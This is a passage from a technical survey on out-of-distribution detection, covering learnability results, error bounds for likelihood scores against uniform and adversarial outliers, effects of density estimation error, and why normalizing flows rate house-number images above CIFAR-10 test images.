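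Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition to non-uniform learnability, which lets the required sample size depend on the pair of inlier and outlier distributions. They also allow any detector. Even then, knowing only that inliers and outliers don't overlap is not enough for learnability. If half of all test inputs are outliers, every learning rule has an expected error rate of at least 25% on some non-overlapping pair.

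The reason is that a finite sample is compatible with many inlier distributions. An unfamiliar input close to the training data could be an outlier or an inlier that the sample missed. The next table lists the further assumptions that solve the problem.

| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable if the sample size may depend on the pair? | Learnable with one sample size for all pairs? |
|---|---|---|
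| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ | Yes | Yes, if the inliers' region has a known maximum diameter |
| A known limit on how sharply the density of the inliers, or of the outliers, can change | Yes | Yes, with the same condition |
| The inliers' region is convex, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The inliers' region is convex and the inliers have a density | Yes | No |

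If a gap wider than τ separates inliers from outliers, the detector can accept every input within distance τ of a training inlier without accepting any outliers. With more training data, the accepted region covers more of the inliers.

If the inlier density can't change sharply, the learner estimates it and accepts the regions where the estimate is above a threshold. The guarantee for this likelihood threshold doesn't require uniform outliers, because the density has to fall gradually to zero before the outliers' region begins. An input with a clearly positive density is therefore a safe distance from the outliers.

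Convexity alone is not enough, because nearly all the inliers could lie on the rim of a disk. The natural method accepts the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains it. The hull of finitely many points on the rim touches the rim only at those points, so it misses almost all other inliers there. This problem can't arise if the inliers have a density, because then they can't concentrate on a rim, which has no area.

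All these results concern learners that see only inliers. Scott and Blanchard note that likelihood thresholds can perform arbitrarily badly when outliers overlap with the inliers and are far from uniform. Their method learns from unlabeled inputs and approaches the best detector for whatever Q produced the outliers, given enough data. In the half-plane example, the unlabeled sample would contain too many points on one side, even though each of those points looks normal by itself.

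### A bound for outliers that are spread out

The guarantee doesn't vanish as soon as the outliers stop being uniform. Suppose the density of Q is at most M times that of a uniform distribution on a region B with volume V. Since 1 − AUC is the average of 1 − u(x) over the outliers,

1 − AUC(Q) = ∫ [1 − u(x)] q(x) dx ≤ M ∫_B [1 − u(x)] / V dx = M · [1 − AUC(uniform)].

If a score has an AUC of 0.99 against uniform outliers and M is 5, its AUC against Q is therefore at least 0.95. Likewise, the share of outliers missed at any threshold is at most M times the share missed when outliers are uniform. Both bounds apply to every score, but likelihood has the strongest AUC bound because no other score has a higher AUC against uniform outliers.

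For standard normal inliers in 10 dimensions and uniform outliers with every coordinate between −5 and 5, 1 − AUC is about 0.00012. Even with a value this small, the guarantee for other outliers weakens quickly, because M grows quickly as the outliers occupy a smaller box, as the table shows.

| Range of outlier coordinates | M | AUC guaranteed by the bound | Lowest AUC possible for that M | Actual AUC |
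|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 | 165 | 0.98 | about 0.98 | 0.98 |
| −2 to 2 | 9,537 | none | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| −1 to 1 | 9.8 million | none | 0.02 | 0.04 |

For the box from −2 to 2, the bound on 1 − AUC is about 1.2, which is uninformative because 1 − AUC can't exceed 1. This is partly because the bound is loose, as the fourth column shows. The bound allows the outliers to have M times the uniform density everywhere, but their total probability must be 1. The worst outliers for the likelihood score have the highest allowed density where p is largest, until their total probability reaches 1. For M = 9,537, they fill a ball of radius 3.64 around the center, and the likelihood score still has an AUC of 0.63 against them.

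Roughly speaking, the bound is useful only if the outliers take up more volume than the inliers. Outliers with a density of at most M/V must spread over a volume of at least V/M. When the uniform region covers essentially all the inliers, 1 − AUC under the uniform distribution is A/V, where A is the average volume of the region where the inlier density is higher than at a random inlier. The bound is therefore A divided by V/M, which is useful only if V/M exceeds A.

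Outliers of practical interest may well take up less volume than the inliers. Zhang and colleagues observe that many more combinations of pixels produce a textured pattern than a smooth one, so the bound may guarantee nothing if the inliers are textured images and the outliers are smooth ones.

### Why uniform outliers are easy to detect in many dimensions

An AUC of 0.9999 against uniform outliers is also less impressive than it sounds. In the box from −5 to 5 in 10 dimensions, an outlier's squared distance from the center averages 83, compared with 10 for an inlier, a difference large enough for many crude scores to detect.

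For example, suppose a score uses only the largest absolute value among an input's ten coordinates. If this value is m for an inlier, an outlier's value is below m with probability (m/5)^10. Averaging this probability over the inliers gives at most 0.001, so the score has an AUC of at least 0.999. The optimal score's AUC is less than 0.001 higher.

Against the outliers between −2 and 2, the likelihood score has an AUC of 0.73 and the largest coordinate has an AUC of about 0.49. A test against uniform outliers in the larger box would barely have distinguished the two scores.

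Uniform outliers in image space look like static, with neighboring pixels that differ on average by a third of the full range. Neighboring pixels in most photographs are much more alike, so a score that measures only this difference would detect nearly all the static, even though it doesn't depend on what the photographs show. A uniform distribution does give some probability to unfamiliar animals and blurred scans, but so little that they have practically no effect on the AUC. A score can therefore be optimal against uniform outliers and still fail to detect any of the unfamiliar animals or blurred scans.

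### The worst case for a deterministic detector

Another argument for likelihood thresholds replaces the assumption that outliers are uniform with a limit on how concentrated they can be. Suppose a deterministic detector accepts the inputs in a set G and flags all others. An opponent who knows G may choose any outlier distribution Q whose density is at most c.

The opponent can put at most c times the volume of G inside it, and no more than a total probability of 1. As long as the whole space has a volume of at least 1/c, the opponent can reach this maximum by filling G up to the limit and putting any remaining probability elsewhere. Hence

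largest miss rate = min(1, c · volume of G).

The detector can influence only the volume of G. If it must accept 95% of the inliers, the set with the smallest volume is an upper level set of p, so a likelihood threshold minimizes the largest miss rate. This is true for every c, so the user doesn't need to know c.

For standard normal inliers in 10 dimensions, the smallest set that holds 95% of them is a ball with a volume of about 5.2 million. If no outlier distribution can be denser than the uniform distribution on the box from −5 to 5, the largest possible miss rate is 0.05%. If outliers can be as dense as the uniform distribution on the box from −2 to 2, they can all lie inside the ball, and the largest possible miss rate is 100%. The same is then true of every deterministic detector with the same false-positive rate, so the worst-case guarantee is no longer a reason to prefer likelihood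 to any other score.

Because c is a limit on density, this argument also depends on the reference measure.

Randomizing can improve the worst case. In the four-cell example, each cell is now a region with a quarter of the total volume and evenly spread inliers. The cells hold 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the inliers. The false-positive rate is 10%, and the outlier density is at most 4/3 of the uniform density, so no cell can hold more than a third of the outliers.

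The best deterministic detector flags all of cell 4 and a third of cell 3. The unflagged region has two thirds of the volume, so the opponent can put 8/9 of the outliers there, and the detector catches the other 1/9. A detector that instead flags each input in cells 3 and 4 with probability 1/2 has the same 10% false-positive rate. The opponent can put two thirds of the outliers in cells 1 and 2 but has to put the rest in cells 3 and 4, where this detector catches half of them, or 1/6 of all outliers.

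Half of the deterministic detector's false alarms come from cell 4, which the opponent can avoid. The randomized detector produces as many false alarms, but spreads them over an area too large for the opponent to avoid.

### A game against an adversary

In *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies*, El-Yaniv and Nisenson analyzed this kind of contest as a game. A learner who knows P chooses a rule with a limited false-positive rate, and an adversary then chooses Q from a set of allowed distributions. They wrote that almost all methods in the field rejected low-density inputs, but that they had found no formal justification for this in the literature.

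They showed that low-density rejection is optimal in the worst case among deterministic rules, provided the set of allowed distributions is rich enough. They first proved this for a finite number of items, where density means the probability of an item. An extended paper, El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, added a version for continuous data that uses minimum-volume sets.

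For finitely many items, the main condition is that if an allowed Q makes one item less likely than another that is more common among inliers, the adversary must also be able to shift enough probability between the two to offset this. In other words, the adversary must never be forced to avoid rare items. A second condition lets the adversary swap two items that are equally common among inliers.

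The set containing only the uniform distribution satisfies both conditions, and so does the set of all distributions. In the continuous version, the set of all distributions with a density of at most c satisfies the corresponding condition, so the argument from volumes is a special case of their theorem.

When the first condition fails, low-density rejection can catch fewer outliers than another rule with the same false-positive limit. Suppose three items have inlier probabilities of 0.06, 0.09 and 0.85, and the false-positive rate may not exceed 10%. A deterministic rule can flag either the first item or the second, but not both. If the outlier probabilities are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, low-density rejection flags the first item and catches 1% of the outliers, while flagging the second would catch 2%.

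El-Yaniv and Nisenson considered an intruder who may try to get past an authentication system by watching how legitimate users behave and imitating their most common actions. Low-density rejection is a poor defense against this intruder because it flags only rare actions. If the intruder always imitates the single most common action, low-density rejection never catches them. A rule that flags only that action would catch them every time, and it is allowed if the action's probability among legitimate users is below the permitted false-positive rate.

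If the adversary can choose any distribution, no rule can guarantee a detection rate above the permitted false-positive rate. A deterministic rule can miss every outlier, because the adversary can pick an item that the rule accepts. The best randomized rule ignores the input and flags every item with the same probability, equal to the permitted false-positive rate. With a limit of 5%, it catches 5% of the outliers.

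To make the game more interesting, El-Yaniv and Nisenson required Q to differ from P by a minimum Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over the outliers. (Averaging log(p/q) over the inliers instead would not restrict the adversary, who could make that average infinite by never using one of the items.) Under this restriction, low-density rejection is still the best deterministic strategy. The learner can find the best randomized strategy by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. If the restriction makes the adversary do worse against the learner's rule, the adversary's best reply uses at most two items.

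They compared the two strategies in simulations with 50 items and a false-positive rate of 5%. For each required divergence, they drew 50 random inlier distributions from each of two families. When the required divergence was small, both strategies missed nearly all the outliers in the worst case. As it grew, the randomized strategy missed significantly fewer outliers than low-density rejection, until the divergence became large.

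Randomizing doesn't always help much, though. In one of their examples, 16 items each have probability 0.05 and one has probability 0.2. With a required divergence of 3 bits, the linear program returned the rule that flags every item with the same probability. Varying the permitted false-positive rate from 0.1% to 99.9% did not seem to change this.

The advantage of a randomized detector also depends on the adversary being unable to predict its random choices. If the detector makes a new random choice each time, an adversary can keep submitting the same input until it passes. If the detector fixes its choices in advance, it becomes a deterministic rule, and an adversary who learns the rule can avoid whatever it flags.

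## What happens when the density is estimated from data

The guarantees so far assume that the detector uses the exact inlier density p. A real detector uses an estimate p̂ fitted to a finite sample. A small error in p̂ lowers the AUC only slightly if the outliers are uniform on a region that contains the inliers, but if the outliers are concentrated, an error too small to noticeably change the average likelihood can lower the AUC from 1 to 0.

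### An error bound for uniform outliers

Suppose the outliers are uniform on a region B of volume V that contains the inliers, and the detector ranks inputs with lower p̂ as more likely to be outliers. In the pair formula for AUC, a wrongly ordered pair contributes |p(x)q(y) − p(y)q(x)|, which equals |p(x) − p(y)|/V because q is 1/V everywhere on B.

Suppose p(x) is larger than p(y), but p̂(x) is no larger than p̂(y). Then

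p(x) − p(y) ≤ [p(x) − p̂(x)] + [p̂(y) − p(y)] ≤ |p(x) − p̂(x)| + |p(y) − p̂(y)|.

So the estimate can reverse two inputs only if its errors at those inputs add up to at least the difference between their true densities. Putting this into the pair formula and integrating over all pairs in B gives

best AUC − AUC(p̂) ≤ ½ · (1/V) · 2V · ∫_B |p(x) − p̂(x)| dx = ∫_B |p(x) − p̂(x)| dx.

The volume cancels, so the bound is the same however large B is.

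The proof also covers any known outlier density q if the detector ranks inputs by q(x)/p̂(x). The bound stays the same because q multiplies the errors and integrates to 1. A good density estimate is therefore useful against any outlier distribution whose density the user knows.

Most density models learn by maximizing the average of log p̂ over the training data. This reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the inlier distribution to the model,

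KL = ∫ p(x) log[p(x)/p̂(x)] dx,

which is how far log p̂ falls short of log p on average over the inliers. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The model can't change the average of log p, so each nat it gains in average log-likelihood on new inliers lowers the divergence by one nat. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds the integrated absolute error by the square root of twice the divergence. Hence

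best AUC − AUC(p̂) ≤ √(2·KL).

If the divergence goes to zero, so does the loss in AUC against uniform outliers.

The bound is often loose. Suppose the inliers are standard normal, the outliers are uniform between −5 and 5, and the estimate is a normal distribution with the right standard deviation but a mean that is off by 0.1. The divergence is 0.005, which gives a bound of 0.1, but the AUC falls by only about 0.0008. If the estimate instead has the right mean and twice the right standard deviation, the integrated error is 0.65 and the AUC doesn't fall at all, because the estimate still ranks points by density in the correct order.

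For images, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with two Glow models, held-out samples averaged 3.45 bits per dimension under the true density and 3.67 under the partly trained model. (Bits per dimension are the average of −log₂ of the density, divided by the number of values in an image.) An image of 32 by 32 color pixels has 3,072 values, so the divergence is about 470 nats and the bound on the loss in AUC is about 31, when the loss can't exceed 1. To guarantee a loss below 0.01, the two figures could differ by only about 0.00000002 bits per dimension. The actual loss against uniform outliers is probably tiny, since even crude scores detect static.

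Reducing the error can also take a lot of data. For densities with two bounded derivatives, the smallest error any method can guarantee shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(4+d)), where n is the sample size and d the number of dimensions. Halving this error takes 128 times as much data in 10 dimensions and about 4.5 × 10^15 times as much in 100. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses this exponential growth to argue for training on labeled anomalies where they exist, because the sample size a classifier needs depends on the complexity of its decision rules and not directly on the number of features. Neural density models can do better than the worst case if their built-in assumptions suit the data, but those assumptions also affect where the errors occur.

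### A contamination too small to notice

Take a perfect model p and a narrow foreign distribution r, whose samples land where p is practically zero. Mix in 0.1% of it:

p̂ = 0.999·p + 0.001·r.

Since p̂ is at least 0.999p everywhere, the average log-likelihood of the inliers falls by at most −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats. The integrated absolute error is at most 0.002, so the AUC against uniform outliers falls by at most 0.002.

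If the outliers come from r, the exact density p gives an AUC of practically 1, but p̂ can be higher at these outliers than at the inliers. For example, suppose the inliers are standard normal in 100 dimensions, and r is normal with half the standard deviation and a center 50 units away. Halving the standard deviation in 100 directions multiplies the peak density by 2^100, or about 10^30, which far outweighs the factor of 0.001. Nearly every outlier then has a higher estimated density than nearly every inlier, so p̂ gives an AUC of practically 0.

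In many dimensions, the foreign distribution needs to be only slightly narrower than the inlier distribution to reach the same peak density. If it holds 0.1% of the probability, its spread must be about 50% of the inliers' spread in 10 dimensions, 93% in 100 dimensions and 99.8% in 3,072 dimensions.

Even with a weight of one part in a billion, the AUC in the 100-dimensional example is still practically 0. The average log-likelihood then falls by at most a billionth of a nat, and a million samples from the model would probably not include a single foreign one. So a model can give foreign images a higher likelihood than its training data even if it almost never generates such an image.

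The earlier bound for outliers with density at most M/V doesn't rule this out, because M is enormous for a distribution this narrow.

A user who knew r could still detect these outliers with the same faulty model, because the ratio r/p̂ is about 1,000 at the foreign inputs and close to zero at the inliers. The AUC falls sharply only because the estimate is wrong in one small region and the detector doesn't use the fact that the outliers come from there.

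Zhang and colleagues give a discrete version. The inliers are a million equally likely items, and the outliers are 1,000 other items. If a model moves 0.1% of the probability to the outliers, spread equally, each outlier gets a probability of one in a million, slightly more than any inlier. The AUC drops from 1 to 0, while the average log-likelihood of the inliers drops only from −13.8155 to −13.8165. With 100 outliers, moving 0.01% is enough to reduce the AUC to 0, and the average log-likelihood drops only to −13.8156.

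A model can give a foreign region higher density than the inliers and still rarely generate samples from it only if that region is small compared with the region the inliers occupy. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, use this to explain why models of complex images overrate simple ones more often than the reverse. In their three-dimensional example, the model's inliers spread out along two directions and are thin in the third. A faraway foreign cluster with a tiny weight δ spreads out along one direction and is thin in the other two. If the thickness is less than about δ times the spread, the foreign cluster has the higher peak density. A complex foreign distribution would fill more volume, so a model that gave it high density would also give it substantial probability and generate samples from it.

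This shows that a good model can have such an error, but not why the error would occur on the images that someone later uses as outliers. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that normalizing flows respond mainly to local pixel patterns. Outlier images with the same patterns as the training images therefore also get a high density. Kamkari and colleagues suspect that other kinds of generative model behave similarly.

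Maximum likelihood does little to correct this. The divergence is infinite if a model assigns zero probability to any region where inliers occur, but it barely increases if the model puts a little probability where they never occur. As Zhang and colleagues note, training on finite data therefore favors distributions that are too spread out.

### Does estimation error explain the failures on images?

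Image models trained on CIFAR-10 often give photographs of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10's own test images. Researchers disagree about whether the true density is also higher for the house numbers.

According to the typical-set hypothesis, even a perfect density model could fail to detect outliers such as images of house numbers. These images might lie in a region where the true density is high but the volume is so small that data almost never fall there, like the center of a normal distribution in 1000 dimensions. If so, a detector should use a typicality test instead of likelihood.

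Zhang and colleagues blame estimation error instead, because they think the two distributions have disjoint supports, which would make the true density zero at every house number.

They argue partly that overlapping supports would have implausible consequences. Even the best detector would sometimes confuse house numbers with animals and vehicles, and a worse density model could beat the true one, as happened with celebrity faces in their Glow experiment. The second consequence is weak evidence against overlap, because the true density is guaranteed to be the best score only for certain outlier distributions, and there is no reason to think that celebrity faces follow one of them.

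They also argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose an input is a series of 100 coin flips, each with a 75% chance of heads. The typical set consists of the series with about 75 heads. It excludes the series with 100 heads, although that is the most probable one. Replacing one series that has 75 heads with the all-heads series gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability, since the all-heads series is 3^25, or about 850 billion, times as likely as the one it replaces. So the typical set isn't the only small set with high probability. A typicality test needs its own assumption about outliers, such as that they often gather near the peak of p.

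Typicality tests sometimes work where likelihood fails. Zhang and colleagues explain this by errors in the estimated model, without relying on the hypothesis behind the tests. If a model wrongly gives out-of-distribution images very high likelihoods, those likelihoods are far from the training average, so a typicality test flags the images even if their true density is zero.

Another experiment used PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. The training data was Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing, and the outliers were the handwritten digits of MNIST. With ordinary likelihood training, the AUC was 0.097. When the same architecture was trained to raise the likelihood of clothing and lower that of digits, the AUC rose to 1.000. The average log-likelihood of held-out clothing was −1562, compared with −1550 for ordinary training, and varied by 6 or 7 between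 runs. This is not a fair test of detection, because the model saw digits during training. But it shows that the architecture can represent a density that ordinary training didn't find, one that describes clothing almost as well and also gives digits lower likelihood.

The experiment can't show which density is closer to the truth at the digits, because held-out clothing gives almost no information about the true density there. Suppose digits had a total probability of one in a billion under the true clothing distribution. Their density could still be very high if they filled a small enough volume. If a model underestimated that density by a factor of a million, its average log-likelihood would drop by only about 0.00000001 nats, which is too little for any test set to reveal.

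Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports are disjoint, even for seemingly disjoint datasets such as CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Adding the slightest Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive at every possible image. Deep density models also spread probability over the whole input space, so Le Lan and Dinh assume that the true density is positive everywhere. Their propositions about changes of coordinates then apply, and even a perfect density model can rank outliers above inliers.

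Noise makes the supports overlap, but overlap alone doesn't make a perfect density fail. Two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 10 apart both have positive density everywhere, yet the likelihood score's AUC is within 2 × 10⁻¹² of 1. The failures on images can occur without estimation error only if the true density is high at the outliers relative to its values at typical inliers.

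Zhang and colleagues' explanation therefore requires the true distribution to give no probability to images like the outliers, though a very low density there would work almost as well. Le Lan and Dinh's propositions explain the failures on images only if these outliers have a high true density when images are represented by ordinary pixel values, and the propositions don't show that they do.

Li and colleagues later trained normalizing flows of several sizes on celebrity faces and used CIFAR-10 images as outliers. The flows with better likelihoods on faces weren't consistently better at detection. Either account could explain this result, since the harmful errors may lie in regions that barely affect the average likelihood, or the true density itself may rank the outliers badly. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detection with generative models, still reports both explanations.

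### Classifying against artificial uniform samples

A detector needs only one level set of p to make a single accept-or-flag decision, so it doesn't have to estimate the density first. Ruff and colleagues note that finding that set by estimating the full density generally takes the most data, because it amounts to estimating all the level sets at once. The full density has the advantage of also ranking the inputs.

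Steinwart and colleagues find such a level set directly, by training a classifier to separate the data from an artificial sample of the reference distribution. They prove that if the classifier is a support vector machine with a flexible enough kernel and suitable settings, the set it finds converges to the true level set as both samples grow.

In their first two experiments, they trained on 1,000 inliers and 2,000 uniform samples in 10 dimensions. The inliers approximately followed a normal distribution or a mixture of two. Fitted models of the correct form did best, and the classifier came next at most density levels. A third experiment used hourly measurements of a computer's outgoing network traffic over 16 months, with 12 features. They trained on 4,000 inliers and 10,000 uniform samples, and the classifier did about as well as a fitted mixture of normal distributions. They also tried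 a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability at each training point, but left it out of the results because it did substantially worse in every case.

In high dimensions, hardly any uniform samples land near the data. Suppose each coordinate of the samples is uniform between −5 and 5. The next table gives the average number of samples needed for one to land in the smallest ball that holds 95% of standard normal inliers.

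| Dimensions | Uniform samples needed for one to land among the inliers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 47 |
| 10 | 1,900 |
| 20 | 4 million |
| 50 | 10^17 |

If no artificial sample lands near the inliers, many boundaries separate the two sets perfectly, and the samples can't show which boundary is tightest.

Tax and Duin (2001) faced this problem in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*. Their detector draws a flexible boundary around the inliers, and two settings control how tight it is. Tax and Duin chose the settings that minimized the average of two rates: the share of inliers flagged, estimated from the training data, and the share of artificial outliers accepted, which measures the volume inside the boundary.

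To waste fewer samples, they drew the artificial outliers from a ball around the data instead of a box. They took normally distributed points, kept their directions and rescaled their lengths so that the points filled the ball evenly. This helps, but in many dimensions even a small gap between the ball and the data wastes most of the samples. If the ball is 10% wider than the inlier region in every direction, about one sample in 3 lands among the inliers in 12 dimensions, but only one in 4 million does in 160 dimensions.

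They tested the method on patches of an image with two textures, treating one texture as the inliers and the other as the real outliers. They used 400 patches for training and 100,000 artificial outliers, and reduced each patch to 160, 35 or 12 features. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Features | Shape filled by artificial outliers | Artificial outliers accepted | Inliers flagged | Real outliers missed |
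|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | Ball | 0.00% | 4.9% | 42% |
| 35 | Ball | 1.44% | 3.0% | 40% |
| 12 | Ball | 4.99% | 6.5% | 16% |
| 12 | Box | 0.01% | 1.6% | 51% |

With 160 features, practically no artificial outliers fell inside the boundary, so nothing in the criterion favored a tighter one. The method chose a boundary close to a plain sphere, which accepted 42% of the other texture. With 12 features and the ball, the artificial outliers gave a usable estimate of the volume, and the method chose a tighter boundary. Switching to a box brought the problem back.

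The shortage of nearby samples matters less if the aim is only a high AUC against uniform outliers. Clémençon and colleagues study the rule that misorders the fewest pairs in a labeled sample, chosen from a class of ranking rules with finite VC dimension. Its expected ranking error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most a constant times the square root of the ratio of VC dimension to sample size. The number of input dimensions affects this bound only through the VC dimension. A classifier trained on a modest number of uniform samples can therefore rank uniform outliers well, because so few of them land near the data that mistakes there hardly affect the AUC. The same mistakes can severely lower the AUC if the real outliers are concentrated near the data.

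Even a tight boundary around the inliers doesn't help if the real outliers are inside it. In another of Tax and Duin's images, the inlier texture showed long straws and the outlier texture showed shorter pieces of similar straws. The outliers formed a compact cluster inside the inliers' region. The method missed 99% of them, and so did a density estimate using a mixture of normal distributions.

*Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) also concludes that uniform noise is inefficient in high dimensions, because filling the space takes a massive number of samples. It reports that deep networks on images don't seem to need that many when the example outliers are natural photographs instead of noise.

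Uniform samples can also serve as a fallback. Scott and Blanchard's method trains a classifier to separate known inliers from unlabeled inputs, some of which may be outliers. If the unlabeled data contain no outliers, the two samples have the same distribution and the classifier's rule could be arbitrary. They therefore add a small share of uniform points to the unlabeled data. Any real outliers outnumber the uniform points and determine the rule. If there are none, the uniform points determine it, and the method finds a level set of p. The share has to shrink as the sample grows. Shrinking it slowly gives better guarantees when there are no outliers, while shrinking it fast gives better guarantees when there are some.

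## How likelihood scores perform on images, tables and learned features

In published tests, likelihood scores have had AUCs from below 0.02 to almost 1. The outliers in these tests come from another dataset, another class or a deliberate corruption of the inliers, never from a uniform distribution. Because the theorem assumes uniform outliers, a low AUC doesn't refute it. A high AUC doesn't confirm that the outliers are uniform. It also doesn't show that likelihood was the best available score, because nobody can compute the likelihood ratio for comparison without knowing the outlier density. Each AUC measures only how well one density model, in one set of coordinates, separates one kind of outlier from the inliers.

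### House numbers rated above the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested density models on images and found that using them to screen a classifier's inputs could fail badly. Bishop had proposed such screening in 1994, and some researchers proposed it again in the 2010s, when many thought that density models would avoid the misplaced confidence of classifiers.

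A small version of Glow trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN, a set of house-number images. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical SVHN image a density about 10^994 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

House numbers also had higher likelihoods than the inliers when the model was trained on celebrity faces or ImageNet, as did handwritten digits when it was trained on clothing. PixelCNN, which models images pixel by pixel, and a variational autoencoder, which models them through a compressed random code, showed the same reversal. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because the house numbers had the higher likelihood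 throughout. Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently reported the same result for Glow that year.

The reversal went only one way. When Glow had trained on house numbers, it gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods, as one would hope.

Later papers measured the AUC of the plain likelihood score. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports an AUC of 0.064 for Glow with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and house numbers as the outliers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) tested Glow and an older flow, RealNVP, in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*. Kim and Yoon (2026) used a residual flow, which has a different kind of invertible layer, in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. *The Signal in the Noise* reports results for a continuous flow, which turns an image into noise by following a differential equation.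 The table gives the AUCs from the last three papers.

| Inliers | Outliers | Glow | RealNVP | Residual flow | Continuous flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.026 | 0.105 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.179 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.529 | 0.560 | 0.635 | 0.496 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.691 | 0.677 | 0.582 | 0.728 |
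| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.980 |
| House numbers | Celebrity faces | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Clothing | Digits | 0.133 | 0.108 | 0.880 | not tested |

The four models give very similar results on the color images, although they differ in design and span several years. Their results differ on clothing and digits, where the residual flow did well and the two older flows ranked most digits as more normal than clothing. Kim and Yoon had enlarged these gray images and copied the single channel three times to imitate color, so either the model or the image format could explain the difference.

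### Variance, neighboring pixels and entropy

A flow computes the log-likelihood of an image by adding the log density of the noise that the image maps to and the log of the map's volume factor. Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that the volume factor was responsible for the high likelihood of house numbers. But when they built a version of Glow with the same volume factor for every image, house numbers still had the higher likelihood.

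For this simplified Glow, they estimated the difference in average log-likelihood by a second-order expansion around the mean image. If inliers and outliers have the same mean,

average over outliers − average over inliers ≈ ½ · Tr[H(Σ_Q − Σ_P)],

where H contains the second derivatives of the log-likelihood at the mean, and Σ_Q and Σ_P are the covariance matrices of outliers and inliers. In their calculation the terms of H that matter are negative whatever values the model has learned, so the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. House numbers have less variance than CIFAR-10 images in all three color channels and a similar mean. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, much like the narrow normal outliers in the earlier examples.

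If the explanation is right, moving every pixel closer to middle gray should raise the likelihood, because it reduces the dataset's variance. The likelihood did rise in tests on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. However, the expansion is crude, and the final formula uses only the variance of each pixel value, ignoring how neighboring pixels vary together.

Kirichenko and colleagues think that these local correlations matter most. Glow and RealNVP consist of coupling layers, each of which splits the image's values into two groups. A neural network sees one group and computes a shift t and a scale s for each value x in the other, which the layer then replaces with

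(x + t) · e^s.

The layer adds s to the log-likelihood, but the log-likelihood falls if the layer's output is far from zero. The layer can therefore use a large s only where x + t is already small, which means −t must predict x well. An image gets a high likelihood when the network can predict its hidden values from the visible ones.

When the two groups of pixels form a checkerboard, every hidden pixel has visible neighbors, and copying their color usually gives a good prediction. A RealNVP trained only on images of clothing could predict the hidden pixels of handwritten digits this way. Copying works best in large areas of a single color, which are more common in images of house numbers than in CIFAR-10 photographs.

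To test this explanation, Kirichenko and colleagues forced the predictions through a narrow layer that could not pass on every pixel's value. The likelihood of clothing stayed about the same, while the likelihood of digits fell below it. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between datasets, because only the architecture changed. The same change helped less with celebrity faces, where house numbers still had slightly higher likelihoods. Coupling layers also can't be the whole explanation, since PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder don't have them. PixelCNN does, however, also predict pixels from their neighbors.

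Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give an explanation that doesn't depend on the architecture. The entropy H(P) is the average of −log p over the inliers, and it is high when their distribution is spread out. For any model p̂, as long as the terms are finite,

average of log p̂ over inliers − average of log p̂ over outliers = KL(Q‖p̂) − KL(P‖p̂) + H(Q) − H(P).

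The divergence KL(Q‖p̂) measures how badly the model fits the outliers, and a worse fit helps detection. But if the outliers have much lower entropy than the inliers, the entropy terms can outweigh the divergence.

The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on house numbers averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on house-number test images, which gives a rough estimate of H(Q). Their CIFAR-10 model averaged 2.389 on house numbers, so KL(Q‖p̂) is about 0.33 bits per dimension, or 1,000 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model therefore fits house numbers much worse than a model trained on them does. But when each dataset has its own model, CIFAR-10 images take about 1.41 bits per dimension more than house numbers do, which is over four times KL(Q‖p̂).

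This problem does not arise with uniform outliers. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution on a bounded region, so if the region contains the inliers, H(Q) is at least as large as H(P). Images of house numbers differ from uniform outliers in the way that hurts a likelihood score most. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also use the formula to explain why ratios of two likelihoods often work better, since the entropy terms cancel on average.

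The formula describes averages, but an AUC depends on how individual inputs rank. The formula also doesn't show whether estimation error causes the reversal. If the true CIFAR-10 distribution never produces house numbers, KL(Q‖p) is infinite for the exact density, so the figure of 0.33 bits results from estimation error.

### Adding noise and smoothing

If low entropy causes the reversal, adding random noise to the outliers should undo it. Kim and Yoon added normally distributed noise to images of house numbers and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on celebrity faces. The AUC rose from near zero to almost 1 once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two to three of an image's 256 brightness levels. The result also fits Kirichenko and colleagues' explanation, because noise makes a pixel harder to predict from its neighbors.

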